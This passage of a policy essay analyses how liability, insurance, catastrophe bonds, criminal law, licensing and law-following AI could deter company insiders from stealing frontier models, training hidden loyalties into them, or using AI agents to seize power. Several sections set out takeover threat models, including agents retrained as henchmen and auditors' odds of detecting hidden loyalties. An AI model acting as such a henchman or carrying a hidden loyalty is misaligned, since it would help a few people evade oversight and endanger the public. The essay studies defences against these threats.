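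No realistic increase in liability would close that gap, because the head of security has only $5 million to lose in court. Protecting the shares would do far more. An independent trustee could hold them and deliver them to anyone dismissed for an honest report. SB 53 provides part of the protection needed by forbidding companies from punishing employees who work on catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company and pass the reports on to directors and senior officers, except anyone accused in them.

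## Would compulsory insurance help?

Compulsory insurance would give another outsider, the insurer, a reason to care what a company's insiders do. It would also make the company pay premiums before any harm happened, whereas a loss from a lawsuit may be years away.

Shavell, who compared insurance with the minimum asset requirements described earlier, gives the example of a person with $100,000 whose activity has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, this person loses $1,000 on average, although the average harm is $10,000. If the law makes them buy $500,000 of cover and the insurer charges just enough to pay the average claim, the premium is $5,000, which they owe whether or not they cause harm. Someone who gained $3,000 from the activity would take part without insurance but give it up if they had to insure.

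The premium can also make people more careful. A precaution that cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves this person only $100 on average if they are uninsured, but it should take $500 off the premium.

People in this position rarely want insurance, so the law has to require it. In another of Shavell's examples, someone with $10,000 has a 10% chance of doing $50,000 of harm, so they lose $1,000 on average. If they bought $1,000 of cover for $100, they would still have a 10% chance of losing their remaining $9,900. Their average cost would rise to $1,090, and only the victim would benefit.

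All this assumes that the insurer can see how careful people are. If it can't, careful and careless people pay the same premium, and insurance makes both less careful. A person with $200,000 who might owe $100,000 has only $20,000 at risk after buying $80,000 of cover. Even someone whom the accident would bankrupt has less to lose, because a $30,000 premium leaves them with $170,000 of their $200,000. Shavell proved that the best insurance requirement does more good than the best asset requirement when insurers can observe care, but either may be better when they can't.

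The same reasoning applies to an AI company guarding against its own staff. The $20 million monitoring system from the earlier example would halve a 1% chance of a catastrophic theft. If that chance is yearly and the company must carry $2 billion of cover, the system would cut a fair premium from $20 million to $10 million a year and pay for itself in two years. But an insurer that couldn't check whether the system worked would have no reason to lower the premium.

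### What could an insurer see inside an AI company?

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) lists questions an insurer should ask about a company that uses AI agents. Several bear directly on insiders, including who is responsible for managing AI risk and what powers that person has, who can get into which systems, where the training data came from, and whether the company records every change. The paper, whose authors include staff of insurers, brokers and AI companies, warns against relying on a yearly questionnaire. Cyber insurers tried this and found that customers often answered wrongly, sometimes on purpose. AI also changes so fast that last year's answers may no longer describe the company.

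Outside evaluators could supply better information, and in late 2026 some began working inside AI companies. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR much the same access as its own employees. Anthropic cannot block their reports, though it can insist on removing narrow pieces of information. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within limits agreed with OpenAI, which can remove confidential details and ask to delay publication.

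These people could tell an insurer a lot about a company's precautions. They could try to copy a model without a second person's approval, or check whether a manager can turn off the access records. Since METR works at both companies, it could also compare them, which would help an insurer decide which to charge more. Trout and colleagues want insurers to charge lower premiums to companies that let evaluators look deeper. They also think insurers would make evaluators more reliable, because an evaluator who misses a problem today loses little money.

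But METR and Apollo Research are known mainly for testing what AI models can do and how they behave. Checking whether a research lead could secretly alter a training run is closer to a bank audit. The companies also agreed to these arrangements voluntarily and wrote many of the terms. An insurer would need the right to see the unredacted findings, and a company might resist because victims could later demand the same documents in court. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers and their customers sometimes suppress the findings of an investigation for this reason.

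Even a perfect inspection would show only how hard the company had made it to misuse a model, not what an employee was planning. So it could help an insurer set the company's premium, but not an individual employee's.

### Why insurers don't cover deliberate wrongs

Lawmakers could require each insider to buy insurance, as they do with drivers. The main obstacle is that insurers refuse to pay for deliberate wrongs. Section 533 of California's Insurance Code provides that an insurer is "not liable for a loss caused by the wilful act of the insured". California courts read this rule into every policy, so an insurer there could not sell cover for deliberate wrongs even at a very high price.

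The rule also reflects what insurers can afford to sell. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI-related dangers with 26 insurance products and exclusions. One of its six tests of insurability is that the loss does not come from the customer's own intentional act. "Shadow AI" (employees' use of AI tools without permission) fails that test, and the paper found no product that openly offers to cover it. By contrast, eight products appear to cover data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from. These counts come mostly from insurers' public descriptions, so insurers would probably pay fewer claims than the counts suggest.

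Without section 533, insurance could remove what deterrence there is. The researcher with $50 million and an 80% chance of having to pay expects to lose $40 million. With a $1 billion policy that covered deliberate acts, the insurer would pay the first $1 billion of damages, so a smaller harm would cost the researcher only the premium.

A law could avoid this by making the insurer pay the victims and then letting it recover the money from the researcher. Victims would receive more, and the researcher would still have $50 million at stake. But the premium would add almost no deterrence. If insurers thought that one researcher in 100,000 would cause $1 billion of harm in a given year, they would charge each researcher $10,000. A researcher who was planning that harm would pay the same premium and consider it a small expense.

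Section 533 does not excuse an insurer from paying for a company's own negligence, even when someone else caused the harm deliberately. In *Liberty Surplus Insurance v. Ledesma & Meyer Construction* (2018), a building company's employee had sexually abused a 13-year-old pupil at a school where the company was working. The California Supreme Court held that the company's liability policy could cover a claim that it had negligently hired and supervised him. On this reasoning, an AI company could insure itself against a claim that its poor supervision had let an engineer steal a model, although the engineer could not insure the theft.

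That cover is weakest when the insider runs the company. A court may treat the deliberate act of someone who controls a company as the company's own, and section 533 would then let the insurer refuse to pay. Standard American liability policies also exclude harm from war, including "insurrection, rebellion, revolution, usurped power". A compulsory policy meant to cover attempts to seize power would have to remove those words.

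### Insurance against dishonest employees

Employers can already insure against deliberate acts by their staff. A fidelity bond, despite its name, is an insurance policy that pays an employer for losses from employee dishonesty. Section 533 does not prevent this, because the insured is the employer, not the dishonest employee.

American pension law makes a version of this compulsory. Under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, almost everyone who handles a pension plan's money must have a fidelity bond of at least 10% of the amount they handle. The law caps the required bond at $500,000 per plan, or $1 million if the plan holds shares in the employer. The bond pays the plan, so the money goes to the people whose savings the insider stole. A law could similarly require AI companies to have a policy that pays members of the public when an insider deliberately misuses a model.

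Ordinary fidelity bonds would do much less. They usually cover the employer's direct loss of money or property, not harm to the public. Many also exclude the value of trade secrets and other confidential information, which is most of what a thief takes when copying a model. Policies commonly exclude theft by a company's owners, so they may not cover a founder's misconduct.

Compulsory insurance could help prevent harm because policies typically end cover for an employee as soon as the employer learns that the employee has been dishonest, even in a small matter. A company that catches an engineer falsifying access records must then either remove the engineer's access or bear the risk itself.

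After paying a claim, the insurer can take over the employer's right to sue the employee. It may pursue the money more persistently than the employer would, since it sues people regularly and doesn't worry about staff morale. Suppose this raises the chance of collecting from the salaried engineer, who has $1 million that creditors can reach, from 50% to 90%. The engineer's expected loss rises from $500,000 to $900,000, but it cannot exceed $1 million. The employee can also raise the same defenses against the insurer as against the employer. If an insurer had covered Société Générale and then sued Jérôme Kerviel, he could have blamed the bank's poor controls, as he did against the bank itself.

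### How much cover can AI companies buy?

People familiar with OpenAI's insurance told the Financial Times that the company had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, Dey reported for Reuters in October 2025. Another person put the figure much lower, but all agreed that it was far too little for the lawsuits the company might face. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the insurance broker OpenAI had used, said insurers lacked enough capacity to cover companies that make models. OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money instead, perhaps in a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures.

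As of 2026, policies written specifically for AI offer at most $50 million in coverage, according to Trout and colleagues. Leung and colleagues list a $50 million policy from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and one from Armilla whose limit rose to $25 million in January. Even $300 million would cover only 0.3% of a $100 billion harm.

Older policies may cover some AI losses because they don't mention AI, but insurers are starting to exclude such losses. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add a standard clause that excludes generative AI from a company's general liability policy. W. R. Berkley, a large insurer, has written a broader exclusion that also applies to policies covering directors and professional mistakes. Trout and colleagues report that state regulators have approved more than 80% of such exclusions.

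Exclusions leave victims with less money, but they might make some executives more careful. An AI exclusion in a directors' policy would put executives' own savings at risk if shareholders sued them for ignoring warnings about an insider. Shavell notes that banning liability insurance can make people who dislike risk more careful, and that the law already forbids insurance against criminal fines.

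Insurers could provide more coverage than AI companies can buy today. Trout estimates that one company could get about $20 billion if it combined several of the largest policies any insurer writes. Trout and colleagues similarly think that private insurers could just about absorb a catastrophe costing in the low tens of billions. All American property and liability insurers had about $1.1 trillion in spare capital, so a $1 trillion catastrophe would use nearly all the money that also backs insurance on the country's houses and cars.

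Catastrophe cover for AI companies is expensive because the risk is new. Insurers told Trout that they might sell an AI company a few hundred million dollars of it for 6–10% of the maximum payout each year, compared with a typical 0.05–0.5% for cyber insurance. Trout expects that nobody would offer cover much beyond $500 million unless the government intervened.

### The American nuclear scheme

Nuclear power had the same problem in the 1950s. Electricity companies would not build reactors without insurance, and insurers would not provide it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required each plant to carry insurance, specified who would be liable, and promised government help with larger losses. Insurers responded by pooling their money in a group now called American Nuclear Insurers.

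The first layer of the scheme today is $500 million of ordinary insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the owners of every reactor in the country must contribute, however well they run their own plants. Since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission last adjusted this second layer for inflation, in October 2023, owners can owe up to $158 million per reactor for each accident, or about $166 million with a possible surcharge, in instalments of no more than about $25 million a year. With roughly 95 reactors, the second layer comes to about $15.8 billion, and the two layers together to about $16.3 billion. Trout and colleagues give about $13 billion for the second layer, which is close to its size before the adjustment. The owners owe nothing beyond these layers, and Congress has committed to deciding what further help victims should receive.

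The Act's definition of covered liability excludes acts of war, workers' compensation claims and damage to the plant itself, but not sabotage. People living nearby could therefore claim if an engineer deliberately caused a meltdown. Someone who intentionally and wrongfully caused an accident could not use the Act's easier rules of proof to claim for their own injuries. Such a scheme can compensate an insider's victims, but it does little to deter the insider, because the money at stake belongs to the reactors' owners.

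Compulsory insurance also gives insurers a reason to prevent accidents. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more where it finds problems. According to Trout, its ratings tend to agree with the government regulator's reports. A 1981 study used premiums to calculate that insurers expected one serious accident per 400 years of a reactor's operation. The most recent government-commissioned study at the time had estimated one per 20,000 years. A later review of actual accidents found that the insurers' estimate was closer.

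The nuclear industry's self-policing is even more relevant to a bad chief executive. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes how nuclear companies also insure one another through a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Members of the mutual must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and normally keeps its findings private. When one company's managers ignored its warnings, the institute went to the company's board and the government regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. An AI institute with the same right could tell a company's board and the regulator that the chief executive had demanded unmonitored use of a model.

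Copying the scheme would be difficult because the AI industry has so few leading companies. If five of them had to provide the same $15.8 billion as 95 reactors, each would owe about $3.2 billion. Inspection would also be harder, because an AI company may replace its strongest model several times in a year, while a nuclear inspector can return to the same reactor.

Trout would nevertheless apply three features of the nuclear system to catastrophes caused by advanced AI. The developer would be liable even if it had been careful, it would be the only party victims could sue, and its liability would be capped. Trout suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would lead companies to scale back their work rather than take more care. Trout's proposal would also cover near misses that could easily have become catastrophes.

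If the developer were the only possible defendant, victims of an engineer who deliberately released a dangerous model could sue the company but not the engineer. Trout and colleagues explain that under such rules the company can usually still recover money from others who were at fault. But the company may not want to sue its own founder, so a founder with $10 billion could escape liability altogether. A law that copied the nuclear rule should still let victims sue anyone who caused the harm on purpose.

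### A mandate for catastrophes only

Trout has proposed an insurance requirement for the few companies at the frontier. It would cover only catastrophes named in the law, not routine losses such as those from a chatbot's wrong answers. Each company would need about $2 billion of cover or more, and insurers could not exclude the failure of critical infrastructure or attacks with biological weapons. At an annual premium of 6–10%, $2 billion of cover would cost $120–200 million a year, and Trout's estimate of when insurers would withdraw suggests that the real price could be higher.

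No insurer is likely to offer this much coverage alone, so Trout would encourage AI companies to form a mutual like the nuclear industry's. If they failed to agree, the government could force ordinary insurers to share the risk. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, did not pay for the research but would probably gain if AI insurance became more common.

The proposal would bar a company from using its own captive insurer, an option OpenAI has considered. Trout's main reason is that a captive would do nothing to correct the company's optimism or its haste to beat competitors. The ban is even more important for insiders, because a chief executive who controls a company also controls its captive and could tell it not to ask about a secret training run. A mutual would answer to all its members, who have strong reasons to stop a competitor from seizing power.

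Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who have studied cyber insurance, doubt that insurers could tell which AI companies are safer. Cyber insurers have struggled to do this for their own customers, and AI is newer and changes faster. Trout accepts that this is a serious problem but replies that a government agency would struggle too, because most of the experts work for AI companies. Insurers can also refuse to cover a company until it takes a particular precaution, as cyber insurers do when they require a second form of identification at login. Even a crude premium, based on a company's size and what people use its products for, would make the company pay more if it did more of a risky activity.

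For insider theft, the conditions an insurer sets would probably matter more than the premium. An insurer can require two people to approve every copy of a model without knowing whether the chance of a theft is 0.1% or 1%. But a crude premium would do little by itself, because a company that paid the same amount with or without access controls would save nothing by installing them.

Terrorism insurance is the closest existing example of insurance against a deliberate catastrophe, and insurers handled it badly at first. Before September 2001, ordinary American business policies covered terrorism at no extra cost. The attacks that month cost insurers about $32.5 billion. Many then refused to cover terrorism, and the premium that Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid for each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. The government later agreed to share future losses, and insurers returned to the market.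 Trout concludes that insurers can price dangers they have thought about, even with little data, but fail to price those they have never considered.

The federal terrorism programme now asks insurers each year to estimate what a particular attack would cost them. Trout and colleagues suggest that the programme could choose an attack in which terrorists use AI. It could also choose one in which an engineer builds a hidden loyalty into a model that a power company then buys. Insurers would at least have to find out how many of their customers used the same model.

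A cap on an insurance policy also limits the insurer's incentive to prevent larger losses. If the policy pays at most $2 billion, the insurer loses the same amount from a $2 billion theft as from a $1 trillion attempt to take over a country. Like Shavell's person with $30,000, it will concentrate on preventing whichever event is more likely. A successful coup might cost it less, because no court would be left to make it pay. But controls that stop an engineer from stealing a model for money would also obstruct one who wanted it for a coup.

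Overlap helps less against a chief executive, who may have permission to use everything. If the executive dismissed the insurer's inspectors, the insurer could refuse to renew the policy. That would matter only if the company could not lawfully operate without insurance and somebody enforced the rule. An executive who expected to control the government within weeks could also ignore the threat of non-renewal if the policy had six months left.

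### Paying the government for the largest risks

Private insurers cannot cover a $1 trillion harm, so Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government should. Any company that trained a model with more than a certain amount of computing power would pay a fee for each training run, and the government would pay for catastrophes too large to insure. The fee would reflect the risk, unlike the fees that nuclear plants once paid for government cover. Trout criticises those fees because they depended only on a reactor's power, so operators paid no less for being careful.

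To estimate the risk, the government would survey experts, including people at the AI companies, using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each person gives an answer and predicts what the others will say. Respondents earn extra for answers that are more common than the group predicted. For example, if respondents expect 15% of the group to say that a disaster is likely, but 30% do, the people who gave that answer receive a bonus. In theory, respondents earn the most by answering honestly, as long as most of the others do too.

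An AI company would still want to understate its own risk to lower its fee. Trout suggests ignoring each company's answers when setting that company's fee, and making sure that most respondents are independent. The government would also fine companies that agreed on their answers in advance and reward anyone who reported the collusion.

A survey could ask directly about insiders. If experts thought that a company had a 0.1% yearly chance of an insider catastrophe costing $1 trillion, a fee equal to the expected harm would be $1 billion a year. Better controls that halved the chance would save the company $500 million a year, far more than the $10 million saving on a $2 billion policy. But outside experts would know little about the company's controls, and employees might not know what their chief executive was allowed to do. Evaluators who had worked at several companies would be especially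 useful respondents.

Trout would spend part of the money on safety research that the whole industry needs, using a formula that favours projects with many supporters. A project's total funding would be the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four companies each gave $1 million to a project that detects hidden loyalties, the government would add $12 million, bringing the total to $16 million, but it would add nothing if one company gave the whole $4 million. This would give companies a reason to support tools that all of them could use, although they might cheat by secretly funding one another's projects.

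The fee's main strength against a coup is that a company would pay for the danger before any harm happened, so it would have paid even if the courts later disappeared. The promise to compensate victims is much weaker, because a person who had seized the government would also control the fund. For a catastrophe that threatened human survival, the fee would in effect be a tax on risk, since governments could not pay compensation either, as Trout acknowledges.

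### Catastrophe bonds

Investors could provide some of the money that insurers lack by buying catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Reti and Weil propose this for AI in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026). Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which keeps it in safe assets, and receive high yearly payments for taking the risk. They get their money back when the bond ends unless the disaster it covers happens, in which case some or all of the money goes towards the losses.

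An AI company would make the yearly payments. The proposal assumes that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year and would demand an extra four to six times that because the danger is so uncertain, for a total of 10–14% a year. If five companies each paid $10 million a year, they could support between $350 million and $500 million of bonds. The market might later grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion, which would still cover at most 5% of a $100 billion harm.

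Each company's payment would also depend on a safety score based on the work of evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. If a company with $100 million of bonds could reduce its payment from 14% to 10% by controlling access to its models better, it would save $4 million a year, and the $20 million monitoring system would pay for itself in five years. Trout and colleagues doubt that bonds could replace an insurer's own inspections. Investors know much less than the companies do, and someone would still have to assess the risk before selling the bond. Catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber insurance.

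One advantage of the bonds over a claim against the company is that the investors' money would already be in a separate account, so victims could still receive it if the act destroyed the company's value. As with an insider's bond, the money would be safer still if someone abroad held it.

The bond's terms would have to specify which event releases the money. A court judgment is accurate but slow, and a successful plotter might prevent one. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a certain amount of computing power, is faster. That trigger would miss an engineer who stole a copy of a model, so the terms would need to list theft separately. Neither kind of trigger would respond to a hidden loyalty that nobody had found. Another option in the proposal is to pay when AI losses across the industry pass a certain total. This avoids arguments about who was responsible,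 but a company would then gain less from preventing its own employees' misconduct.

A market in catastrophe bonds could also give insiders a new way to profit from a disaster. The proposal suggests that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares, which would probably fall after a disaster. An engineer who planned to release a dangerous model could make the same bet, or bet against the bonds themselves if the market allowed it. Insiders can already bet against their own company's shares, and an unusually large bet would leave a record. The terms of the bonds should at least forbid anyone with access to the models from trading the bonds.

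## What can the state do that private sanctions cannot?

Lawsuits, bonds and insurance all threaten someone with a loss of money. The state can also take away a person's freedom, and it can step in before anyone has suffered harm.

In his 1985 article on criminal law, Shavell argued that courts should use fines as far as they can and add prison only when an offender can't pay more. A fine only moves money from one person to another, whereas a prison needs guards and buildings, and its inmates can't do their usual work. While an offender can still pay more, a court could raise the fine, shorten the sentence and deter the same people at a lower cost.

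Prison is more likely to be necessary when offenders have few assets, a good chance of escaping punishment or a lot to gain, because each of these can make the necessary fine larger than their assets. Greater harm also strengthens the case for prison, but less directly. Threatening long sentences to prevent $10,000 of damage would be wasteful. As the harm grows, it becomes worth deterring even people with a great deal to gain, who respond only to severe threats.

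AI insiders can easily meet all these conditions. Suppose somebody offers the salaried engineer, who has $1 million that creditors can reach, $2 million for a copy of a model. If the chance of getting caught is 50%, a fine would have to exceed $4 million to deter the engineer, who would have only $3 million even with the bribe. Someone who hides a loyalty in a model might have only a 5% chance of getting caught, so the fine would have to be more than twenty times the gain. With a 50% chance of getting caught, a fine of just over $200 million would deter a founder with $10 billion from stealing something worth $100 million, and prison would add little. But if the prize is control of a government, even the founder may not have enough money for a fine to work.

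The state can threaten every insider with a life sentence, and the threat may cost little in practice. Shavell (1987), in *The Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent*, showed that if courts had perfect information, the best system would deter everyone it could and never imprison anybody. Real courts know less, so some people do go to prison, but the state will rarely have to pay for a life sentence if very few insiders ever attempt a coup.

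### How much does prison add?

Suppose the researcher with $50 million would want at least $500 million to spend the rest of their life in prison. If a failed plot brings an 80% chance of losing both money and freedom, the expected loss is at least eleven times as large as it would be with the same chance of losing only the money in a lawsuit.

| Chance of success | Prize deterred by a lawsuit | Prize deterred by a lawsuit and life in prison |
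|---|---|---|
| 1% | $4 billion | $44 billion |
| 10% | $360 million | $4 billion |
| 30% | $93 million | $1 billion |
| 50% | $40 million | $440 million |
| 90% | $4.4 million | $49 million |
| 99% | $0.4 million | $4.4 million |

The threat of prison still weakens as success becomes more likely, since the police won't arrest a plotter who controls them. Prison would have to seem as bad as losing about $124 billion to deter a researcher with a 99% chance of success from pursuing a $1 billion prize.

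Prison is especially useful against plots that fail early. In the earlier example of a plot that the company stopped after $10 million of harm, the threat of a lawsuit deterred only plots with a prize below $19 million. Adding life in prison for the attempt would raise that limit to about $950 million. Criminal courts usually punish attempts more lightly than completed crimes, but Shavell found no support for this discount in the theory of deterrence. The discount makes even less sense for a coup, because courts may be able to punish only the attempts that fail. Reducing sentences for people who abandon a plot and report it would be more useful, since it gives accomplices a reason to stop.

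Punishment, like damages, has an upper limit. Someone who already faces life in prison cannot get a longer sentence for doing ten times the harm. The maximum sentence can also be much lower than life. Under American federal law, stealing a trade secret carries up to ten years in prison for each offence, or fifteen if the thief intends to benefit a foreign government, whether the secret is worth $10 million or $10 billion. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of both crimes for taking confidential files about the company's AI technology.

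Prosecutors must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, while most civil plaintiffs need only show that their claim is more likely true than not. If a failed plot therefore carried a 50% chance of prison but an 80% chance of paying damages, the researcher's limit at a 30% chance of success would be about $680 million instead of $1 billion.

### Investigations and failed plots

A private person who suspects an insider usually has to file a lawsuit before demanding documents. With a judge's approval, police can search the insider's home and computers and listen to calls. Prosecutors can promise an accomplice immunity and then force them to testify, since a witness who still refuses can go to jail for contempt. Prosecutors can also often freeze the proceeds of a crime before trial, which plaintiffs in injury cases almost never manage to do.

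An arrest may end a plot by separating the plotter from the company's computers. Economists call this incapacitation, and it works even on someone who doesn't fear prison. But a prisoner's AI agents could keep working, so the police would have to find and stop them too.

Courts can also punish a failed plot. In September 2025 Brazil's Supreme Court sentenced former president Jair Bolsonaro to 27 years and three months in prison for plotting to stay in power after he lost the 2022 election. The heads of the army and the air force had refused to join him.

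American criminal law might not cover a coup plot that relied on AI instead of human accomplices. Seditious conspiracy, the federal crime closest to planning a coup, requires at least two people to agree to use force. *Law-Following AI* describes two other federal crimes, both punishable by death in the worst cases. One is conspiring to stop people from exercising their constitutional rights, and the other is deliberately using official power to violate those rights. A chief executive who used only AI agents would have no co-conspirators and might hold no public office. They might also have permission to use every computer involved, so a hacking charge could fail. Lawmakers could fill this gap by making it a crime to train a hidden loyalty into a model, even if nobody had used the model yet.

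### Preventing the act

In his 1993 article on law enforcement, Shavell compared sanctions that follow harm with earlier kinds of intervention. A town can fence off its reservoir, fine anyone who dumps waste there, or wait until people fall ill and make the polluter pay.

Fines for a dangerous act can be much smaller than fines for the harm it causes, because courts can impose them every time someone commits the act. Suppose that switching off a model's access records leads to $100 million of harm one time in 1,000. If courts fined engineers only when harm followed, the fine would have to be $100 million, which few could pay. A $100,000 fine for every switch-off would have the same average cost, and a salaried engineer could afford it. If a company put this fine in an employment contract, it might violate contract law's rule against penalties, but that rule doesn't apply to fines that lawmakers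 set.

Some people will commit a harmful act whatever the punishment. Shavell argues that the state should then try to prevent the act. This requires officials to recognise danger in advance, and their precautions will also restrict people who would have done no harm.

One method is to require companies to get a licence before they train or run the most powerful models. Regulators could refuse a licence to any company whose chief executive, acting alone, could remove safeguards. They would need inspectors to check that the safeguards remained in place. Anthropic and OpenAI invited the evaluators who now work inside them, whereas a state inspector could have a legal right to enter.

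The state could also vet people before they receive access. *Law-Following AI* notes that people with felony convictions generally can't join the FBI or the armed forces, and usually can't get a security clearance. But vetting works poorly when dangerous people are rare. Suppose one AI employee in 10,000 is a serious threat, and a background check flags 90% of those people and 5% of everyone else. In a company of 5,300, the check would flag about 265 harmless employees and have only a 38% chance of flagging anyone dangerous. Vetting would also come too late for many founders, who are already in charge.

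Another method is to divide authority over dangerous abilities. At least two people must act together to launch an American nuclear weapon, which guards against a rogue officer, but the president can order a launch without anyone else's agreement. A two-person rule at an AI company would have a similar weakness if both people answered to the chief executive. To prevent this, someone outside the company would have to approve the most dangerous steps, such as removing a model's safeguards.

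Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, would use regulation mainly to fill gaps left by liability. Regulators know less about advanced AI than the companies do, so some of their rules will be too strict and others too weak. A company that expects to pay for harm will adopt the obviously sensible precautions without being told to, and has a reason to invent better ones. This is a good argument about accidents, but it assumes that the company's leaders want to avoid the harm. A chief executive planning a coup could use the company's knowledge to get around the precautions. Weil accepts that liability has limits. For example, companies may be unable to keep out a foreign government's hackers however much they stand to lose, so he thinks rules and direct government help with security may be justified there.

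### Amodei's proposals and regulatory capture

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an outline for a federal law that uses several of these methods. He proposes risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of the whole industry. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), the government could block a model's training, release or use inside the company if the risk to the public was unacceptable, and evaluators would have "roughly employee-like access".

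The state's power over a model's internal use matters most against insiders, because someone plotting to misuse the model may never want to release it. The tests Amodei proposes would focus on biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other national security risks. Lawmakers would need to add tests for hidden loyalties and misuse by executives, which an ordinary safety test could easily miss.

The limit on self-improvement could also help, because a much stronger model would have to wait before helping to build its successors. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) puts the wait at 60 to 90 days, and Stanton reports that Anthropic already waits 14 days voluntarily. If auditors had a 5% chance each week of finding a hidden loyalty, their chance of finding it before the model could pass it on would be about 10% with a two-week wait and 49% with a thirteen-week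 wait.

Amodei would keep lawsuits alongside the new rules. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and agrees with his view that obeying those rules should not protect a company from liability. But Amodei would make companies pay only if they had failed to take reasonable care. If an engineer stole a model from a careful company, victims might be able to sue only the engineer.

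David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. According to VandeHei and Allen, he argued that big companies could absorb the fixed costs but that the plan would not work for the many small models businesses customise. If testing and audits cost $50 million a year, they would take 0.1% of revenue at a company earning $50 billion, but half at one earning $100 million. Fewer competitors would also leave more power with the leaders of the remaining companies, which would work against the purpose of a law against coups. Exempting companies without frontier models would reduce this problem, though VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about small models too.

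Amodei wrote in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that Anthropic's support for regulation had already brought accusations of this kind. Karpf (2026) criticized his plan in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. Karpf asked whether the industry should police itself at all, and thought people should stop entrusting Amodei with so much power. The November essay is partly consistent with this view, since it warns against treating self-regulation as a complete solution. A self-interested proposal can still be a good one, but legislators should get advice on its details from people who don't work for the companies.

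No such law existed in early December. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto any attempt to regulate AI.

### AI that refuses illegal orders

An AI system that refused to help with crimes could stop an insider without a court. *Law-Following AI* proposes that AI agents in high-stakes jobs, especially in government, serve their users only within the law. It compares AI henchmen to the "bad man" whom the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described in 1897, who obeys the law only to avoid the consequences of breaking it. A law-following agent would refuse an illegal order even if nobody could find out.

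This could make the researcher less likely to succeed, as Brazil's commanders did to Bolsonaro when they refused to join him. If it cut the researcher's chance of success from 90% to 30%, the combined threat of a lawsuit and prison would deter attempts to win prizes of up to $1 billion, instead of $49 million.

The article would require people to show that an agent follows the law before using it in such a job. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) similarly calls for proof that an agent will obey the law, even when told not to, before it receives government power. Technical controls could also keep AI henchmen off large computer systems.

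*Law-Following AI* prefers law to ethical rules chosen by AI companies because elected legislatures make the law and courts can settle disputes about it. It leaves open exactly which laws AI agents should follow, but gives priority to the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and the basic rules on harming others.

During a coup, however, people may disagree about what the law is. A president might declare an emergency that government lawyers call valid and judges call illegal. The article quotes a suggestion from *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future, that military AI could stay out of a real constitutional crisis and leave it to human soldiers. A coup would then at least need human cooperation again. But if the plotters took over the legislature and courts, law-following agents might enforce the plotters' laws. An agent might also help with the early stages of a plot because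 each order was legal, as in Forethought's scenario of the AI workforce that carries out unethical orders.

The other main objection is that an insider might change the system. A research lead could retrain an agent to be a henchman, and even an honest company might fail to build an agent that reliably follows the law. *Law-Following AI* acknowledges that present training methods offer no strong guarantee, and *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) also examines the technical obstacles. Law-following AI therefore can't replace outside control over who trains the models. It would help most against insiders who can use a model but can't alter it, including many government officials.

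### When officials are the threat

Officials would hold all these powers, and they may want to seize control themselves. An agency that could inspect every AI company would have access to all their secrets. If it could also refuse licences, it could punish companies that opposed the government and favour one that agreed to make its models loyal to the president. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process for blocking models, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Such a process would help against a biased regulator, but probably not against a president who ignored court orders.

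A new agency could make it less likely that a company insider seizes power, but more likely that government officials do. Suppose the chance of an insider seizing power in the next ten years is 0.2%, and an agency would halve it. If the agency's powers raised the chance of officials seizing power by more than 0.1 percentage points, a coup would become more likely overall. Nobody can estimate these chances well, so it makes sense to prefer powers that would be of little use to a plotter. For example, an inspector who can read access records but can't alter a model is less dangerous than an official who can order changes to it.

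One response would be to keep AI agents out of government. *Law-Following AI* takes no firm position on this but gives several reasons for doubt. Agents could make public services much better, officials may need trusted AI to check what private AI systems are doing, and a government that refused to use agents might fall behind foreign rivals. Weil points out that if the state took over the AI companies, liability and most regulation would start to break down, because the state would have to enforce the rules against itself.

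Dividing power within government seems safer. Amodei thinks a federal law should generally set a minimum and leave states free to go further. A president who appointed a friendly federal regulator would then still face California's inspectors and prosecutors. Private lawsuits are similarly useful because a president cannot order victims to drop them.
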